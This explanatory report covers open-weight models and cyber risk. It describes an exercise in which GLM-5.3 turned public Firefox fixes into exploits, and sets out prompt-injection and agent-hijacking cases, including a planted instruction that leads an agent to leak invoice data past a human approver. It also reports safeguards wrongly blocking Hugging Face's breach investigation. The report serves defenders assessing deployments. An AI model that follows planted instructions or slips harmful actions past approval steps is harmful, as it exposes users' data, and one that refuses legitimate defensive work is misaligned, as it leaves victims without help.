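A developer could try to make the model less capable of cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training data. This approach is promising because an attacker who downloads the model can't gain the missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals.

But a model can probably learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming and defensive security material, and removing that material from the training data would make the model worse at the work most customers want. An attacker could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning method would be a good way to measure how much effort that takes.

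### Epoch AI's exercise with Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, for Epoch AI) tested what GLM-5.3 could do to real-world software. It focused on the Firefox browser and a well-known weakness in how developers release updates. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users. In the meantime, anyone who reads the code can work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the fix yet.

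GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, building a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt and only the information available when that version came out. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's.

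Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. That total includes early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A new attacker would probably spend somewhere between $1,000 and $17,000, depending on how much of the preparation they had to repeat. An organised criminal group could afford either amount, and many people could afford $1,000.

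The exercise doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into any software it targets. Ament and colleagues spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. They caution that a more capable open-weight model might do better, and mention early test results suggesting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then due in early November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at such attacks. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix should make further attacks of this kind harder. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

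Even with these limits, this is the most informative test of GLM-5.3 as an attacker's tool, because the software and its flaws were real. It also complicates the idea that defenders with a lead of several months can patch everything first. Attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so faster patching can expose more flaws to them unless users get the updates just as quickly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is slow compared with an exploit that takes 12 hours to build.

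### Have open-weight models led to disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued since April 2026 that the alarm about open-weight models and hacking is exaggerated. But he acknowledged that month, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, which were about more hypothetical dangers.

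Lambert was able to test the argument against GLM-5.3. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, Lambert wrote that it had crossed the threshold set by Mythos and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also said that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert thought there would have been more incidents, but that this would have been an acceleration of what was already happening rather than a sudden leap.

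A few weeks later, so many critical flaws came to light that people began calling the month "Black October". They included flaws in GitLab and one that became known as PHP2Shell. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that reported hacks had increased and that the specialists who respond to them were under strain. Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but felt "nervous" about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for forcing the industry into an expensive change in how it maintains its software.

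The October disclosures are weak evidence for or against open-weight models. The people who find and report flaws are often defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, had already led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai lists another 2,436 that its own models found. A surge of disclosures could therefore come mostly from defenders using AI, including models that nobody can download. We could blame open weights only if we knew which model found each flaw and whether attackers had used the flaw before it was reported.

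Evidence of this kind is especially hard to get for self-hosted models, because no provider has records of what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on their own machine, and the resulting attack may look like any other. Blanco notes that as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is consistent both with no such attacks having happened and with several having been carried out by careful attackers.

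Axios mentions one case that comes closer. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent is a program that calls a model, and the model may be open-weight or API-served, so this case also doesn't show whether the attackers ran the model themselves.

Lambert's claim about disaster is better supported. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or hospitals across a country, everyone would know, even if nobody could name the model. No such attack happened in the first two months. Some people had predicted something like it. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Other warnings were more careful. Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could be severe", and the writer Zvi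 Mowshowitz predicted chaos, which Lambert considers a more reasonable forecast.

The claim about a leak in April is much harder to defend. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and similar models to fix flaws. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of those fixes existed. GLM-5.3 had a mild effect, perhaps because such models were never very dangerous, or perhaps because defenders' head start worked. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the next release. If the head start worked, publishing weights as soon as a model is ready would be a mistake.

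Two months is also a short time, because criminals have to learn to use a new tool, build software around it and choose their targets, as Epoch AI's $100,000 of preparation suggests. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Defenders use the same models

The strongest example on the defenders' side comes from Hugging Face, which was breached in 2026. The breach involved OpenAI's models, and *when guardrails go wrong* describes it as an accidental attack. Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation, but the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 instead.

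An investigator has to work out what malicious commands were meant to do, and a filter can misclassify that work as planning an attack. If a model refuses both kinds of request, it protects some people from attacks but leaves other victims without help. Anthropic and OpenAI try to solve this by giving vetted organisations access to less restricted models, but an organisation that hasn't registered by the time it finds an intruder may not be able to wait for approval. It can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

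The case shows that strict refusals can hinder defenders, which a robustness score doesn't measure. A model that declined every security question would do very well on a refusal test but would have been no use to Hugging Face. *when guardrails go wrong* takes the case as clear proof that open models make cyber defence easier, but one investigation is too little evidence for that, particularly as the safeguards could have been better designed.

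Open-weight models also help find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says its models have found more than 1,000 critical or high-severity flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company offers to scan the code of open-source projects, many of which couldn't pay for scans. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

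Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos's point is most persuasive for organisations with old software and few technical staff. GLM-5.3 might find a flaw in a hospital's booking system just as quickly for the hospital as for a criminal. But the hospital then has to get its supplier to write a fix, test it and install it without interrupting care, while the criminal only has to use the flaw before the fix is installed.

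## What does a low aggregate score mean for a particular deployment?

In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 on CASI, F5's robustness score, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. A company considering self-hosting GLM-5.2 can conclude only that, in F5's tests, more attacks, or easier or more damaging ones, got past GLM-5.2 than got past the higher-scoring models. It should therefore rely less on GLM-5.2's refusals and more on limits that hold even when the model misbehaves. F5 Labs recommends comparing CASI scores with each other and reading them alongside the exact version, the test date, the intended use and any other protections.

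The score doesn't measure how likely a breach is or how much the company would lose. GLM-5.2 has the same score whether the company gives it access to the canteen menu or the payroll.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much the harm from a model's weakness depends on the permissions it has. Five small open-weight models worked with simulated files, calendars, email and payments, and read text containing malicious instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the action each model requested next, then replayed the identical request under different permissions. With broad permissions, harmful actions went through in 37.8% of decisions for Llama 3.1 8B, about four times the 8.9% for Qwen3 4B. With permissions limited to what the task needed, none went through for any model, even though the models had still requested 2,054 forbidden actions.

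A score may not apply to a different configuration either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports several attack success rates for agents that could delete files. One fixed wording of the attack succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, while the average over many wordings was 12.9%. With new wordings and a system prompt that explicitly prohibited deletion, the rate was 1.76%. All three figures can be correct, and a company that knew only one could badly misjudge its own agent.

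### Why a high score doesn't clear a model

A model can do very well on one kind of attack and badly on another. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested small open-weight models on 94 prompt injections and, separately, on 73 jailbreaks:

| Model | Successful prompt injections (of 94) | Successful jailbreaks (of 73) |
|---|---|---|
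| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 8 |

Llama's jailbreak result is even worse than it looks, because 20 of its 73 attempts timed out. A buyer looking at only one column would choose Llama from the first but Qwen from the second.

Some of the perfect scores in the same study are also less impressive than they seem. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B resisted all 94 injections, but often by returning an empty reply, which avoids leaking a secret but would also leave a customer's question unanswered.

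Even a strong model can fail if an attacker keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the public competition on indirect prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results for the model as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that gave this agent unrestricted access because of the 4.7% figure would be taking a large risk.

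A high score also leaves out bugs in the serving software and misuse by people who run the model themselves.

### One low-scoring model in three settings

Suppose the company has three possible jobs for GLM-5.2.

The first is an offline summariser, which condenses long reports for staff. It has no tools, so hostile text can't make it send or delete anything. Jailbreaks hardly matter, because only employees can use it and they have little to gain from them. The main danger is a misleading summary. A supplier's report could contain a hidden instruction to leave out a failed safety test, and a manager might then approve the product.

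The most useful sub-score here is the ASR for instructions planted in documents, ideally documents like the company's own. Watson and colleagues' test with safety data sheets is a much closer match than CASI. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on an agent's actions do nothing to prevent this kind of harm. For example, in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026), the best defence stopped every attack in the test from sending an unauthorised email, but injected content still got into 63.7% of the summaries. Staff should therefore check the original report before making an important decision. The company should also make sure that the program displaying the summaries doesn't load images or links from the internet, because those requests could carry data out.

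The second job is a public chatbot that can read internal documents. Strangers can write to it directly and try again after each refusal, so the low CASI score is more relevant than in the other two settings. The company should check the multi-turn ASR, the share of goals that attackers reach within many tries, and the results for extracting confidential text. It should consider the results for offensive replies separately, because they call for different precautions than leaks of confidential documents.

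The documents the chatbot can search matter even more. If it can find only published manuals, the worst outcome is probably a screenshot of an embarrassing answer. But a score of 93 would not be a good reason to put the chatbot online if it can find the payroll. The search tool should return only documents that the visitor is allowed to read. If some of those documents contain text from outsiders, such as customer complaints, the results for planted instructions also matter.

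In the third job, the model is an agent that reads and sends email. Anyone who knows the address can send it hostile text, so the company needs the ASR for agent hijacking, particularly for adaptive attacks and for actions such as forwarding or deleting messages. Jailbreak results matter much less, because the agent's users are the company's own staff.

The CASI score may overstate GLM-5.2's risk in this setting, since none of the public attacks hijacked it in CAISI's simulated office. But some tailored attacks did, so the company shouldn't rely on that result to let the agent send confidential files to strangers.

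### When a weaker model makes a safer system

Suppose attackers hijack model A in 20% of attempts and model B in 5%. Model A runs with an independent approval step that stops 95% of harmful actions. Model B has no such step. The chance that one attempt causes harm is:

A: 20% × (1 − 95%) = 1%

B: 5% × 1 = 5%

A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time against system A, which is built on the weaker model, and 5% of the time against system B. But a persistent attacker is still likely to succeed against A. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% against A and 99% against B. If A's 1% comes from a few emails that work every time, an attacker who finds one can keep using it until someone notices.

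Model A keeps its advantage as long as the approval step stops more than 75% of harmful actions. People may not manage that. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful. With an ordinary prompt describing the next action, they approved 55% of the harmful ones. Other volunteers saw the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The best interface contained the same facts but also put together what the action would lead to. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated gate, a program that tracks where the agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's rules. This table applies their results to model A:

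| Approval step | Harmful actions it lets through | Harmful attempts with model A |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 5% | 1.0% |
| Automated gate | 12% | 2.3% |
| People, best interface | 24% | 4.8% |
| People, full log | 33% | 6.5% |
| People, ordinary prompt | 55% | 11.0% |

A is more than twice as risky as B with an ordinary approval prompt, but about equally risky with the best interface. Each interface had only 20 volunteers, so the gap between the best interface and the log could be chance, but the gap between either of those interfaces and the ordinary prompt is much larger.

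The 1% figure assumes that every harmful action goes through the approval step and that the approver stops 95% of the harmful actions that follow a successful hijack. Testers might instead have measured the 95% on obvious cases, such as a payment to a stranger. If the attacks that fool model A also tend to produce plausible requests, the approver might stop only 60% of those requests, and A's rate would rise to 8%.

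An adaptive attacker would try to make a harmful action look routine to the person approving it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to fill the report with raw invoice data, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

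Attackers can also benefit from tired reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files. In 80 of them, the users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Turning on automatic approval would put model A back at 20%. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers may have been unusually alert, because half the requests they saw were harmful. An employee who has approved 500 harmless emails in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

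The approval step still gives A an advantage. If both models are open-weight, an attacker can practise on a private copy of either one. Suppose the attacker eventually finds a way to hijack both every time. If the approval step still stops 95% of the resulting actions, A's rate rises only to 5%, while B's rises to 100%.

### What controls achieve and what they cost

Filters are usually the easiest control to add, but they often help less than their makers' results suggest. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on some of the tasks in their agent-hijacking benchmark, INFUSE, where agents were most vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Two filters, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, each reduced this to about 44%. Both were originally meant for chat, which may explain why they missed so many instructions hidden in files.

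Better instructions to the agent cut the ASR much more, to 14.3%. Nguyen and colleagues told the agent to follow only the user's original request and repeated this after every step. With these instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks, but Gemma 3 12B completed 17 points fewer.

Against jailbreaks, checking the model's replies seems to work better than checking the user's requests. When Jaiswal and colleagues filtered incoming messages, about 42% of attacks still succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B. Having a second model review each reply was the most effective of their five defences, though it can double the user's wait.

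Filters also block some harmless requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%). A chatbot that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would turn away 10 at the lowest rate and 220 at the highest. A very low rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a filter that blocks almost nothing will also have one.

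It can be hard to tell whether a filter is blocking anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated a filter's refusals from those of the model behind it. Depending on the test conditions, the same filter accounted for none of the refusals, 41% to 45% of them, or 99%. It accounted for none when the harmful request arrived in a form it couldn't read. The 99% came from a test that showed the filter the plain request behind a disguised attack, although a real filter would see only the disguised version. A company that replaces a cautious model with a more compliant one, and expects the filter to make up the difference, may find that most of the refusals had been coming from the model.

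Filters and better instructions both depend on a model recognising hostile text. Narisetty and colleagues describe earlier research in which adaptive attackers beat most of twelve such defences more than 90% of the time. Restricting what the agent can do avoids this particular problem, but the results vary a great deal:

| Control | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on legitimate work |
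|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions written by hand for each task (Hagverdiyev) | 8.9% to 37.8% | 0% | No permitted request refused |
| Automated gate, Llama 3.1 8B (Hossain and colleagues) | 43.3% | 5.0% | Completed runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120 |
| Permission policy written by a model (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8% | 4.2% | Completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| Permission policy for command-line agents (Nguyen and colleagues) | 6.5% to 55.5% | 27.1% to 63.5% | Completed tasks fell by about two-thirds or more for three of four models |
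| Separate agents for reading and sending email (Cheng and Tsao) | 100% | 0.31% | Not measured |

How much permissions hinder an agent seems to depend largely on how well they fit the job. Hagverdiyev knew exactly which files and actions each task required, and so could block everything else without interfering with the work. Few companies could write permissions by hand for every request. Hagverdiyev also didn't check whether the agents' final answers were correct.

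Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, had the self-hosted model Qwen2.5-7B write the policy and update it during the work. This took about 15 times as many model calls and blocked a lot of useful work. An attack designed to fool the policy-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the researchers caution that the attack may have been weak. A stronger model might write better policies. With CaMeL, another system that enforces rules outside the model, an agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

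A policy tailored to one environment may interfere even less with ordinary tasks. *LivePI* (2026) extended an existing set of rules with seven more for sensitive resources such as cryptocurrency wallets. Together with a second layer of defence, the extended set reduced the attack success rate to 0% in the paper's tests and caused little disruption across 123 ordinary tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues found no clear benefit from permissions for agents that do everything through a command line. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ASR rose from 6.5% to 27.1% with permissions, and they don't explain why. Telling harmful commands from necessary ones is probably much harder than with separate tools for reading and sending email, because an agent might use the same command to install a useful program or a malicious one. Nguyen and colleagues used their own adaptation of the policy system for these agents, so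 another version might do better.

A model's own resistance to prompt injection therefore matters more for a command-line agent than for one with a few well-defined tools. In the same benchmark, Meta's SecAlign training reduced the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 29.6% to 7.8%. A company with a low-scoring model and a command-line agent might do better to change the model than to write more rules.

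Isolation stopped nearly all the attacks in one email test. Cheng and Tsao, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, began with 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then split the work between two agents. One could read email but not send it, and the other could send email but saw only the first agent's summaries. Two of the attacks still worked, but none did when the first agent also had to put its summaries into a fixed format.

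The 100% in the table reflects how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks, and some would probably have failed on a second try even without the change. They didn't try attacks designed to survive being summarised, and nearly two-thirds of the summaries contained injected text that a better attack might use. They also didn't measure how often the second agent lacked a detail it needed to write a proper reply.

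Controls can also fail when they lack information. Hossain and colleagues' gate blocked any action whose history it couldn't trace, so when some of the agent's records were missing, the share of legitimate runs completed fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. When attackers adapted to the gate, the number of harmful runs that got through rose from 6 to 12 of 120.

### How to read a score

Suppose the company wants to use GLM-5.2 for the email agent and has found the CASI score of 46.58.

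1. **Identify the threat.** Write down who could get hostile text to the model and what they would want. Here, a stranger sends an email to obtain a customer's data. If the worry is that criminals will run GLM-5.2 themselves, the company needs a capability score instead.

2. **Check the version.** The tested weights should be the ones the company will run. A compressed or fine-tuned copy may behave differently, and so may a model with a similar name. F5 Labs found that results varied by version and by month.

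3. **Compare the configuration.** Look at the system prompt, reasoning setting, filters, tools and agent program. If the tester used a chat window and the company will use an agent, the score is only a rough guide. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in different agent programs, most of them failed.

4. **Look at the attacks.** Find out whether the testers used a fixed list or adapted to the model, how many tries they made, and what counted as a success. Ignore small differences between models unless the margin of error is smaller still.

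5. **Find the relevant sub-scores.** For this agent, they are the hijacking results for sending, forwarding and deleting email. If the publisher gives only an aggregate, the company should treat a low one as a reason to test the model carefully before using it, and a high one as no reason to skip the test.

6. **Retest the deployed system.** Run the attacks on a copy of the whole system, with made-up customer data and its real permissions and approval step. F5 Labs suggests checking where the system runs, which networks it can reach, how it logs and blocks actions, and where people are involved.

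The retest should record separately whether the model followed the attacker's instructions, whether a control stopped the action, and whether the agent finished its legitimate work. Hagverdiyev warns that a low overall rate doesn't show which layer prevented the harm. If the model resisted every attack, the approval step may never have received a harmful request, so the test may not show whether that step works.

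Testing the layers separately also saves effort. If the true rate is 1%, 300 attempts on model A's complete system would produce only about three successes. But the same attempts would produce about 60 hijacks, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the approval step stops the resulting actions. The company should test the approval step with these actions rather than invented ones, because they are what it will face in use. It should mix them into a much larger number of ordinary requests so that reviewers don't expect attacks to be common.

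The company should retest whenever it changes the model, system prompt, tools or permissions, and especially when it adds a tool. If someone connects the offline summariser to email, its CASI score stays the same, but a planted instruction that could previously only distort a summary might now make the summariser send the report to a stranger.
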